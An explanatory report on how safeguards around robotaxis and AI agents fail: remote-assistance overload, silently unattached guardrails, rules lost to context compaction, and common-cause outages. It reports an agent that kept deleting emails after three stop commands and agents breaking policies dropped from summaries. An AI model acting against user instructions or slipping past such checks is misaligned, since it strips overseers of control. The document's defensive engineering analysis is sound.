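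Human reviewers of software agents can run out in the same way. Suppose a bank merger gives 300 of the wholesaler's suppliers new account numbers in one week. A person has to confirm each change, and if each takes 15 minutes of phone calls and paperwork, the work adds up to 75 hours. That would fill nearly the whole week for two reviewers and leave little time for the rest of their queue. The wholesaler can at least hold the payments while the reviewers catch up.

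According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives told the March hearing that the surge in requests from the cars had also delayed answers on the first responders' hotline. This made it harder to report stuck cars when more cars were getting stuck. San Francisco dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

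### Telling the cars about the blackout

An operator could hire enough people for the worst hour. In the example's 10-minute case, that would take at least 73 workers, about 60 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Waymo mainly cut the number of requests instead. It can now tell its cars that a region is blacked out, and they should then cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. A single dark signal presumably leaves some uncertainty about what the car has detected, and information that the whole district has no power removes most of it. One update from Waymo can replace thousands of separate answers, and it takes no longer to prepare for 800 cars than for eight. For the example's 20 workers to keep up with requests in the 10-minute case, the update would have to remove almost three-quarters of them.

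Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. In December, about 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the decision to suspend service. If the queue builds as fast as it does in the example, most of the damage has happened by then, so an alert in the first few minutes could help more than a larger staff.

The repair means that the cars make more decisions alone, in a situation where Waymo once wanted a person to check. Whether this is safe depends on how often the remote workers used to refuse, which Waymo hasn't disclosed. If they nearly always agreed, the check added delay and very little protection. Waymo describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment, and its cars' record of 7,000 crossings suggests that it is right to drop many of the confirmations. But people had checked some of those crossings, so the record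 is weaker evidence of what the cars will do without confirmation.

The traffic signal update addresses only blackouts. After an earthquake, the cars might all need help with blocked roads or damaged bridges, and the update would not reduce those requests. The SFMTA also wants companies to plan for communications outages, during which the update might never reach the cars.

### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

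At least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police confirmed the stoppage. According to other reports, the cars had lost their link to Baidu's cloud, but this explanation deserves less confidence.

If those reports are right, Wuhan and San Francisco had two different failures that looked the same from the pavement. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars could reach remote workers, but the workers were too busy, and their queue could shrink as they worked through it. A car that has lost its link can't join a queue, so neither extra staff nor a message about the state of the traffic lights would help it. It could get out of the way only by using what it already had on board.

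The cause also affects how a company should test its cars, because a car that passes a test for one cause could easily fail a test for the other. Engineers could prepare for a repeat of San Francisco by sending a simulated fleet's worth of requests to the real staff and timing the answers. They would have to prepare for a lost link by disconnecting a moving car and seeing where it stops.

### California's 30-second rule

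California passed a law on the hotline problem, AB 1777, in 2024, before the blackout, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the text published by FindLaw, companies with driverless cars must run and staff an emergency phone line so that a remote human operator answers within 30 seconds. The operator must know the situation of the company's cars on public roads and be able to immobilize a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that reaches an operator within 30 seconds.

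One call lasted 53 minutes, but the city's dispatchers made only 31 calls in five hours, about one every ten minutes. Including all the time on hold, those calls added up to half of the five hours. A handful of people who did nothing else could have answered nearly every call immediately. Police and firefighters in the street may have been calling too, so the true load was probably higher. The 30-second rule therefore looks easy to meet, as long as the people who answer the hotline don't also have to answer the cars.

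But answering a call quickly doesn't clear the road. City staff first called Waymo about the blocked ambulance at 5:28 p.m. and asked it to move the car. At 5:55 they called again to ask when a field team would arrive. Waymo had known about the problem for 27 minutes by then, so answering the first call faster would have saved little of the delay. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the March hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to.

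Other parts of the law address this more directly. Companies must give police and firefighters access to any manual override in the car and train them to use it. When an official sends a message to clear an emergency zone, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. At 5:32 p.m. on the night of the blackout, the city sent such a message about a fire. It sent another at 5:37, and a Waymo car was still blocking a fire crew at 5:43.

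It is unclear whether Waymo has met the 30-second limit since July, because neither the company nor the state seems to have published answer times. The first large test came three days after the law took effect, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter that Mayor Daniel Lurie later wrote to the state's transportation secretary, which said that, according to reports, manual overrides on Waymo's cars "did not work as designed". These reports are a warning sign about the override, but they don't show how quickly Waymo answered calls. Waymo blamed unplanned road closures for part of the congestion in a statement to Gazetteer SF.

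About a week after the holiday, Elias said that the QR codes on the cars, which firefighters can scan to report a blocked road, work only some of the time. The codes are a separate channel from the phone line, so this doesn't settle the question either.

The law relies heavily on the companies' word. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cannot renew a permit or approve an expansion of where a company's cars can drive unless the company certifies that it complies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes new rules that may provide better evidence, because they require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilized. The department can also limit a company's fleet size or where it operates. It has already acted against Waymo, ordering the company off the state's freeways on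 17 November 2026, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked that order to its cars' encounters with construction zones, and the hotline does not seem to have played a part.

Legislators have since moved towards penalizing the obstruction itself. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes SB 1246, a state law that lets local authorities fine companies up to $10,000 when their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The law also requires stronger operator support from 2028. A fine tied to the length of the obstruction gives companies a reason to fix whatever is slowest, whether the phone line, the remote controls or the tow truck. The ambulance's 40-minute delay would probably have qualified for a fine, but a delay of 30 minutes or less would not.

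## Safeguards that disappear without an alarm

A system can fail closed only if something signals that its safeguard is missing. The robotaxis in San Francisco stopped because they had sent requests and received no reply. If a fault had caused every request to receive an automatic "go", the cars would have kept driving, and Waymo might have learned of the problem only from a crash.

A hidden failure raises no alarm, so people find it only through a test or its consequences. If the wholesaler's classifier has a visible outage, the agent's software gets no answer and does whatever its engineers chose for that case. In a hidden failure, everything looks normal. A bad update might make the classifier return "allow" for every action, or a settings change might stop the software from sending it payments to check.

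A working but inaccurate classifier also returns "allow" for some fraudulent payments, so a single payment may not show whether the classifier is inaccurate or stuck on "allow". The difference appears over many payments, because an inaccurate classifier still blocks some fraud and a stuck one blocks none. A hidden failure ends once engineers notice it and restore whatever broke.

### What a hidden failure costs

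NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the standard formulas for the share of time a component is unavailable. If people notice the failure at once, the share is roughly

failure rate × repair time.

If only a test can reveal the failure, the share is roughly

failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

The division by two is needed because the failure could have begun at any time between two tests, so on average it has lasted half the interval by the next test.

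Suppose the classifier fails once a year. If the failure is visible and repair takes an hour, the classifier is down for one hour a year, or 0.011% of the time. If the failure is hidden and the company tests the classifier once a month, it is down for an average of 365 hours a year, or about 4% of the time, which is 365 times as long. The table shows how the time between tests changes the result for an agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour.

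| Time between tests | Average time before discovery | Share of the year missing | Unchecked actions per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 365 hours | 4.2% | 365,000 |
| One week | 84 hours | 0.96% | 84,000 |
| One day | 12 hours | 0.14% | 12,000 |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 0.006% | 500 |
| Five minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.0005% | 42 |

Repair time adds to these figures if the agent keeps running during the repair. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives the example of a safety valve in a subsea oil well. The valve fails eight times per million hours, operators test it every six months, and a repair takes a month because a rig has to come. Repairs leave the well unprotected about 0.6% of the time, and undiscovered failures add about 1.75%. The repair time no longer counts if the operators put the well in a safe state first. The wholesaler can do the same by holding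 payments as soon as a test fails.

The formula for hidden failures also assumes that a test finds all of them. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this overly optimistic for many industrial systems, where a thorough test may be impractical or even dangerous. What a test misses can matter more than how often it runs. Suppose the wholesaler's five-minute test detects nine in ten hidden failures, and only a yearly audit finds the rest. With one failure a year, the failures that the test misses would leave the classifier missing about 5% of the time (0.1 × half a year). A complete test once a month would leave it missing slightly less of the time.

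*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's safety regulator, HSE, limits its version of the formula to protection that a plant needs no more than once a year. If the wholesaler's agent attempts one fraudulent payment a year, monthly testing leaves about a 4% chance that the classifier is missing when it does. If the agent attempts one a day, about 15 typically get through between a hidden failure and the next test, unless someone notices the losses first.

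### FirstEnergy's alarms on 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of the great North American blackout, the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, lost its alarms without anyone noticing. Operators relied on sounds and on-screen messages to learn when a power line or generator changed state. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm, and new data piled up until it overflowed the software's memory.

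The rest of the control system still collected accurate data, so operators could have searched the screens by hand if they had known the alarms had failed, but the system had no alarm for that failure.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed, and everything on it moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Both servers automatically paged the IT staff, who started work on the problem but did not tell the control room. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server. Its diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm process was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether their alarms were back.

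The operators missed other clues. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Control-room charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement. Three major lines touched trees and failed between 15:05 and 15:42.

A control room operator told the IT staff about the alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid one. An entry in an operator's log mentions lost alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell when the operator wrote it. A complete restart would have fixed the alarms, but the staff decided against it because the grid was already precarious and the restart would have taken away more of their tools. The cascade that blacked out the region began about 24 minutes later.

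Working alarms would have alerted the operators to the first of those three failures an hour before the cascade, although they would not have kept the trees off the lines. According to the investigators, the operators already needed to act at that point.

The regional grid coordinator, Midwest ISO, also had a hidden failure that day, caused by a repair. An analyst had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid so that its data could be corrected. By 13:07 the analyst had good results from manual runs, but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered the mistake at about 14:40. NASA lists failing to restore a component after a test among the errors that analysts should include in their models. The wholesaler should therefore test its classifier after every repair or temporary bypass, as well as on a schedule.

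### Guardrails that receive no traffic

An AI guardrail can stop checking traffic even though nothing in it has broken. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* documents AISIX, a gateway between applications and AI models. Operators attach each guardrail to the models, teams or users whose traffic it should check. A guardrail with no attachment checks nothing, and the software treats this as a valid state. This can happen when someone deletes the model the guardrail was attached to. The dashboard then shows the guardrail as "Not attached", and the gateway logs a single warning.

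A change that seems unrelated can have the same effect. Suppose the wholesaler attaches a guardrail to one model, and an engineer later adds that model to a group that distributes requests among its members. AISIX applies the guardrails attached to the group, not those attached to its members, so a request to the group can reach the same model without the check. Setting the guardrail to fail closed makes no difference, because the gateway never calls it.

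AISIX also runs no guardrails on file uploads. The usage record for an upload has empty guardrail fields and nothing to indicate that a check is missing. API7 documents all of this openly, so customers can plan around it, but anyone who looks only at the settings page could easily believe that a fail-closed guardrail covers everything.

### Instructions that drop out of the context

Missing context is the kind of hidden failure most specific to language models. Suppose someone renames a category in the wholesaler's instruction store, and a search for payment rules now returns an empty list. An empty list is a normal response, so the agent starts work without the rule about new bank accounts, and its emails and orders are as fluent as before. An ordinary program might crash if a required file were missing, but a language model can carry on with whatever text it has.

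The software can catch this fault by refusing to start if the list is empty or lacks a rule that should always be there. The disappearance of a rule during the session is harder to catch.

The lost instruction in Summer Yue's email incident of February 2026 seems to have been a failure of this second kind. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Yue wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction. Screenshots show Yue telling the agent to stop, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., while it kept running commands.

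OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that Yue had to intervene physically and that hundreds of emails were lost. However, the entry contains AI-generated text, and the AI Incident Database refers only to an attempt to delete emails. Yue's own explanation is plausible but partial, since a lost instruction could explain why the agent started deleting but not why it ignored three new instructions to stop.

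Experiments give better evidence about the cause. In the recreation by Wang and colleagues, the summary omitted the instruction in 28 of the 30 sessions with unapproved deletions. It also omitted the instruction in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing, so the user would have seen no sign that the safeguard was gone.

### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions into conversations of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions. Far more survived in shorter conversations, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of agent transcripts. Marking an instruction as important helped somewhat, raising survival from 24% to 38% in one case.

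Most of the models that wrote those summaries were fairly small, and many of the conversations were artificial. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models on long programming tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a rule that has dropped out rarely comes back. The models left out rules even though the software's instructions explicitly told them to preserve constraints.

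Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Newer models may leave out even fewer. The task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when the software compacted more often, so an engineer who watched only the scores would not have noticed that rules were disappearing. The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

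Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second AI judge. This is probably a better guide to everyday coding than the 17% from the artificial conversations, but the losses varied widely by type of instruction. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files on disk, but a prohibition, such as the wholesaler's rule about new bank accounts, may exist only in the conversation.

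Chen found that a single compaction raised the average rate of policy violations from zero to 30%, with rates for individual models ranging from zero to 59%. In a further test with four rounds of compaction, the rate reached 78%. In 81 episodes scored by several AI judges, agents broke 40% of the policies that the summary had dropped and none that it had kept.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. In Chen's experiment, GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that switched to a cheaper summarizing model could therefore weaken its agent's safeguards without changing the agent.

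### Keeping rules out of the summary

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone. A summary that has lost a rule looks the same as a summary of a conversation that never contained one. The software therefore needs a separate copy of the rules.

Chen's remedy is to store each rule outside the conversation and insert it word for word after every compaction. This worked for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Rules also survived intact in the system message, which holds the operator's fixed instructions and which many agent frameworks leave out of compaction.

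Both methods need someone to identify the rules in advance. For instructions that users give along the way, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a running list. The list retained over 90% of the instructions, and a model given this list complied in 93–96% of tests. That is far better than an ordinary summary, but not fully reliable. The wholesaler's bank-account rule is known in advance, so the company should reload it word for word after every compaction.

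Another approach is to shorten the conversation without rewriting it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which software replaced old tool results with placeholders. The user's words could stay unchanged, and the agent solved as many programming problems as it did with summaries, at lower cost.

The same paper describes a related fault in long-term memory, where software merges old notes into new ones. The merged note may keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. If the wholesaler's agent had noted "supplier reports a new account, not yet confirmed", the merged note might give only the new account number. This loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with how much authority it carries eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

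### Detecting a missing safeguard

Engineers have three main ways to detect a hidden failure. A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows a component is running. A known-answer test sends the safeguard an input whose correct response is known, such as a fake payment it should block. A reconciliation compares the number of checks with the number of actions taken.

| What has gone wrong | Heartbeat | Known-answer test | Checks against actions |
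|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's server has crashed | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it if the agent carries on |
| The program is running but frozen | Usually misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the agent carries on |
| The classifier returns "allow" for everything | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Some payments take a route with no guardrail | Misses it | Detects it only on that route | Detects it |
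| A rule has dropped out of the agent's context | Misses it | Detects it only in that session | Misses it |
| The classifier works but judges badly | Misses it | Detects only the errors it samples | Misses it |

Heartbeats are fast and use few resources, but they show only that something is running. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics had the same limitation. In November 2025, Cloudflare's email filter kept running with less information about senders, and a heartbeat would have missed that too.

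A known-answer test could have exposed FirstEnergy's problem within minutes. If the system had generated a fake line fault every five minutes and checked that an alarm sounded, the first test after 14:14 would have failed. Testing that often would add only 288 checks a day to the wholesaler's about 24,000 real ones.

The fake payment has to take the same route as a real one. If the test program calls the classifier directly, it won't detect that the agent's software has stopped doing so. The payee must also be an account that cannot receive money, because a failed test means the payment went through. One test covers only part of what the classifier does. A classifier that has lost its list of suspended suppliers may still block a payment to an unconfirmed account, so each source of data needs its own test. Intermittent faults take longer to find. If the classifier fails on one request in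 ten, a test that runs every five minutes will take about 50 minutes on average to detect the fault.

If the rule is an instruction in the agent's context, the software can search for its exact words before each payment. This works if the software inserted the rule word for word, but if a summary has paraphrased it, another model has to judge whether the meaning is intact. Chen's AI judges agreed on only 62–83% of cases, and one of them marked every rule as missing. An exact match is more reliable, though it shows only that the rule is present, not that the agent will follow it.

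Reconciliation works best when the two counts come from separate records. The wholesaler could compare the bank's list of payments with the classifier's log of verdicts, and any payment without a verdict would reveal a gap. The gateway's own counters are less useful for this because API7 records a bypass when a guardrail runs, fails to complete a check, and lets the traffic through. An unattached guardrail never runs, so its bypass count stays at zero.

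The number of blocks is another useful signal. If the wholesaler's roughly four false blocks an hour occur at random, a gap of more than three hours would happen by chance only about once in five years. A gap that long would be good evidence that the classifier is stuck on "allow" or no longer receives the agent's actions. But by then the agent would have taken 3,000 unchecked actions, so this check should supplement the five-minute test, not replace it.

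An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. FirstEnergy's servers paged the IT staff, but the operators were the ones who needed to know. The wholesaler could send each test result straight to the agent's software, which would hold payments unless a test had passed in the last ten minutes. If the test program itself failed silently, payments would then stop within ten minutes.

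## Common-cause failure and the limits of adding copies

With a test every five minutes, the wholesaler soon knows when its classifier is down, but purchasing must still stop or run unchecked until the classifier returns. The company could avoid that choice by buying a second classifier to take over when the first is down. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, they will almost never be down together. But they may well share a dependency, such as a cloud provider or login system, whose failure stops both.

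A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail because of one shared cause. On 23 July 2026, an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes for a region that OpenAI used. OpenAI (2026) recorded errors in ChatGPT, Codex, its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) and image-moderation requests. All four were affected because they had lost the same network, not because one had brought down the others.

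Two other patterns can look like common-cause failure from the outside. Separate failures can overlap by coincidence, as when Cloudflare's status page went down during its November 2025 outage. In a cascade, one component's failure makes the next one fail. For example, the code editor Cursor, which runs on other companies' models, had errors for about two hours on 3 September 2026 because Anthropic's models were having errors, according to Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026).

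Adding copies helps when separate failures happen to coincide, but not when a common cause reaches every copy. To stop a cascade, engineers have to keep the first failure from spreading.

### What a safeguard and its backup can share

| Shared cause | How it could stop both of the wholesaler's classifiers |
|---|---|
| Cloud region | Both run in the same group of data centres, which loses its network |
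| Content-delivery network | Requests to both pass through one company, such as Cloudflare |
| Login service | Both rely on the same service to confirm who is calling |
| Software version | The same bug crashes both on the same input |
| Configuration push | One bad settings file reaches both within minutes |
| Base model | Two suppliers build their classifiers on the same company's model |
| Power | Both sets of servers draw on the same substation or generators |
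| Staff | The same two engineers maintain both, and both are on holiday |

FirstEnergy's main and backup alarm servers in 2003 ran the same stalled program, so the backup was no help.

A bad configuration can return after engineers have removed it. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update stopped one of OpenAI's internal services from retrieving user data. Logins and other functions failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Engineers reversed the update within an hour. OpenAI then found that a bug in its deployment system had let an automatic process apply the same update again, about an hour and a half later. A backup classifier that took its settings from that system could have failed both times that night.

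Login failures are a particular problem for backups, because the software may have to log in to a backup it contacts only in an emergency, whereas it normally has a connection to the main classifier open already. Four days earlier, database restarts had stopped new logins to OpenAI's products, but people already signed in to ChatGPT could continue, and OpenAI reported no direct effect on API completions.

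Models with different names can also run on the same infrastructure. On 4 March 2026, an internal scheduler at OpenAI ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which cut the capacity available to several models for about 30 minutes.

### The beta-factor model

The nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed the simplest model of common-cause failure in 1975. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. Let *q* be the fraction of time each classifier is down. If shared outages last about as long as separate ones, each classifier is down for a fraction β*q* of the time from shared causes and (1 − β)*q* from its own causes.

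Both classifiers are down when a shared cause has struck, or when two separate outages happen to overlap. Separate outages are independent, so the chance of an overlap is (1 − β)*q* multiplied by itself. Adding the two parts gives

both down ≈ β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

(This counts some moments twice, when a shared outage falls within separate ones, but the error is negligible for small *q*.)

Suppose the wholesaler has moved to a better classifier that is down only 0.1% of the time, and buys an equally good backup. If their failures were independent, both would be down for one-millionth of the time, or 32 seconds a year. With a beta of 10%, shared failures take both down for 0.1 × 0.001, or one ten-thousandth, of the time, and separate failures that happen to overlap add less than one-millionth. Both are then down for a total of 53 minutes a year. If the agent fails open, it takes about 880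 unchecked actions in that time, compared with nine if the failures were independent.

With a third classifier, the last term becomes ((1 − β)*q*)³, but the first stays the same.

| Beta | Two classifiers: all down, per year | Three classifiers: all down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 1% | 5.8 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 5% | 26.8 minutes | 26.3 minutes |
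| 10% | 53.0 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 20% | 105.5 minutes | 105.1 minutes |

One classifier would be down for almost nine hours a year, so a second copy is well worth having. At a beta of 10%, a third saves only about 25 seconds a year. No number of copies can reduce the downtime by more than a factor of 1/beta, which is ten here, and the second copy nearly reaches that limit. Halving beta, perhaps by moving the backup to a different cloud region, would save 26 minutes a year.

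### Where values of beta come from

The nuclear industry estimates beta from records of real failures. Two guides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NUREG/CR-4780 (1988) and NUREG/CR-5485 (1998), set out the methods. For a pair of components, the basic estimate is

β = 2*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂),

where *n*₁ is the number of events in which one component failed and *n*₂ the number in which both did. Eighteen single failures and one double failure give 2/20, or 10%. One plant sees too few double failures for a good estimate, so analysts pool events from many plants and judge whether each could have happened at theirs. When they have nothing better, 10% is a common starting value.

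Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist. Engineers score a design on matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training, then convert the score into a beta. This ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that make decisions, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves.

The 2010 edition also corrects for the model's assumption that a shared cause always disables every copy. If one working component out of three is enough, engineers halve beta. The wholesaler's third classifier would then cut the 53 minutes to about 26, a worthwhile gain but far smaller than the thousandfold improvement that independence would give. The uncorrected model may be more accurate for three identical classifiers, because a bad settings file can easily reach all of them.

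These numbers come from hardware, which is a serious objection to using them here. The IEC checklist covers only hardware failures. Unlike two pumps, which can wear out at different times, two copies of a program contain exactly the same bugs.

Software teams also have too little data to estimate their own beta. Suppose the wholesaler's classifier has had 20 outages and the backup stayed up through all of them. Beta could still be 14%, since even at that rate the backup would stay up through all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that beta is below 1%, the company would need about 300 outages without a double failure. At one outage a month, that would take 25 years, and the suppliers would have replaced their software many times by then.

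OpenAI's records give a crude estimate of how often one incident affects several products. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* counted 36 incidents on OpenAI's public list for July 2026. The three July incidents described above each affected ChatGPT, the API platform and Codex, so at least 8% of the month's incidents affected more than one product. Their share of the total downtime may be larger, because the one on 23 July lasted nearly seven hours. But these products all come from one company, so the figure is a poor guide to how often two classifiers from different suppliers would fail together.

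Published uptime figures don't help much either. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI reported 100% availability for Codex over a 90-day period that included all three incidents.

It is true that nobody can give a precise beta for an AI safeguard, so the wholesaler cannot tell whether to expect six minutes or 53 minutes a year with both classifiers down. But even with a beta of 1%, the double outage lasts about 11 times as long as it would if the failures were independent, so a beta of zero is a worse assumption than any of the engineers' values.

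### When failing together is worse, and when it helps

The beta factor describes a safeguard and its backup failing together, so the company loses protection it paid for twice. Two other correlations affect the wholesaler's exposure, and one reduces it.

A safeguard may be most likely to fail when danger rises, as happened when the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers. Suppose fraudsters send fake invoices to the wholesaler in occasional bursts. These bursts take up 1% of the year but account for half of the wholesaler's fraudulent payments. They also overload the classifier, which is down for 5% of those hours and 0.05% of the rest.

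The classifier's average downtime is still about 0.1%, so its uptime report looks excellent. But 2.5% of fraudulent payments arrive while it is down, about 25 times as many as the average suggests. In general, the share of dangerous actions that meet a missing safeguard is

*q* × (rate of dangerous actions while the safeguard is down ÷ average rate).

A second classifier with the same capacity would face the same flood, so it might add little protection when the company needs it most.

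A system can spend less time running unguarded if some outages stop both it and its safeguard. An agent that fails open keeps acting when its only classifier is down. If their outages are unrelated, the agent runs unguarded for almost nine hours a year. If half of the classifier's downtime comes from provider-wide outages that also stop the agent, that figure drops to about 4.4 hours. Hospitals may wait longer for supplies during the shared outages, but no unchecked payments go out.

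The wholesaler could easily undo this by accident. If it gives the agent a backup model from another provider but leaves the classifier where it is, the agent will keep running through the provider-wide outages. The company has then improved its uptime and doubled its exposure. It should add the backup classifier first, or make payments fail closed. (A shared stop is also no comfort for a system without a safe state, such as a robotaxi in traffic.)

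### The outages of 3 September 2026

Three of the largest AI services in the United States had overlapping outages on the morning of Thursday 3 September. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Company statements in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) provide the main explanations, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok.

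| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI's Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error, with a fix at about 15:17 |

The length of OpenAI's outage is unclear. OpenAI said the routing error lasted 34 minutes, but Xinhua also mentions a second period of errors, and Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) shows the incident open on OpenAI's status page for nearly two hours.

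Anthropic's outage affected seven models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, according to the company's updates reproduced in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026). Anthropic identified the cause within 15 minutes of its first notice, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 took longer to recover than the other five models.

Some reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth failure. Schoon (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* that Google never reported an outage. Notebookcheck found only about 500 user reports of problems with Gemini, against more than 35,000 for ChatGPT. These reports are weak evidence that Gemini failed, because people who cannot reach one chatbot may well report problems with others.

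### Shared infrastructure, displaced users or coincidence

Memphis, where SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, is the best candidate for a shared cause. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* lists Anthropic as the data centre's user. Claude and Grok failed within about seven minutes of each other. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologized afterwards to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude users saw "overloaded" errors, which would fit a sudden loss of servers, though an AI wrote that summary.

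But Grok probably doesn't run in Colossus 1. SpaceX rented the building to Anthropic after latency and mismatched chips made it hard to connect to SpaceX's other data centres (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* adds that Anthropic took all of the building's capacity. The shared cause would therefore have to be something separate buildings have in common, such as a power supply or a network link.

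A power problem is a plausible cause of the September outage. A month earlier, Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) cited one person who said that gas turbines at the Colossus facility had developed cracks, but nothing public connects those cracks to the outage. Another Claude model, Sonnet 5, also had a separate 19-minute incident that ended half an hour before Grok failed, so Anthropic may have had trouble of its own that morning.

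A shared cause for all three services is harder to find. Some coverage blamed an outage in a Microsoft Azure region in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no such outage in Azure's incident history. Amazon and Google reported no cloud downtime either, according to ITPro, and Cloudflare said its services were operating normally.

People may have switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it after Claude and Grok went down. That could explain why ChatGPT failed later, and would make its outage part of a cascade. But OpenAI's trouble began 80 minutes after Anthropic's, early in the working day on the US west coast, so demand was probably rising anyway.

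OpenAI's own explanation was a routing error, which sends requests to the wrong place. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), another AI-generated summary, mentions "404" errors, which usually mean a server cannot find a page. Overload would more likely produce timeouts or "overloaded" messages. Both explanations could still be true, because a surge in traffic could have triggered an automatic routing change that went wrong.

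Coincidence is a better explanation for OpenAI's incident than the headlines suggested. OpenAI logged 55 incidents in July and August, almost one a day. At that rate, there was about a 10% chance that a new one would begin during Anthropic's outage of nearly three hours. Most of the 55 were probably smaller than this one, so an equally disruptive incident was less likely.

Overlaps between providers are also common if every logged incident counts. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026) counted 88.8 hours of incidents at Anthropic and 44.8 at OpenAI in one month. Even if these incidents were independent, they would overlap for about five hours a month. People rarely notice because most incidents affect only some users or models. A larger overlap occurred in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages on the same morning, according to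 Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

The same calculation suggests that the Claude and Grok outages were unlikely to coincide by chance. Anthropic had five major incidents in January. At that rate, the chance that one would begin within seven minutes of a given Grok outage, before or after, is about one in 640. That figure overstates the evidence against coincidence, since people examined this morning only because the services failed together. But even with a dozen Grok outages a year, a match this close would happen by chance only about once in 50 years.

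Most likely, one fault in Memphis affected both Grok and Claude, and a separate error occurred at OpenAI. Someone with access to the companies' internal records could check this.

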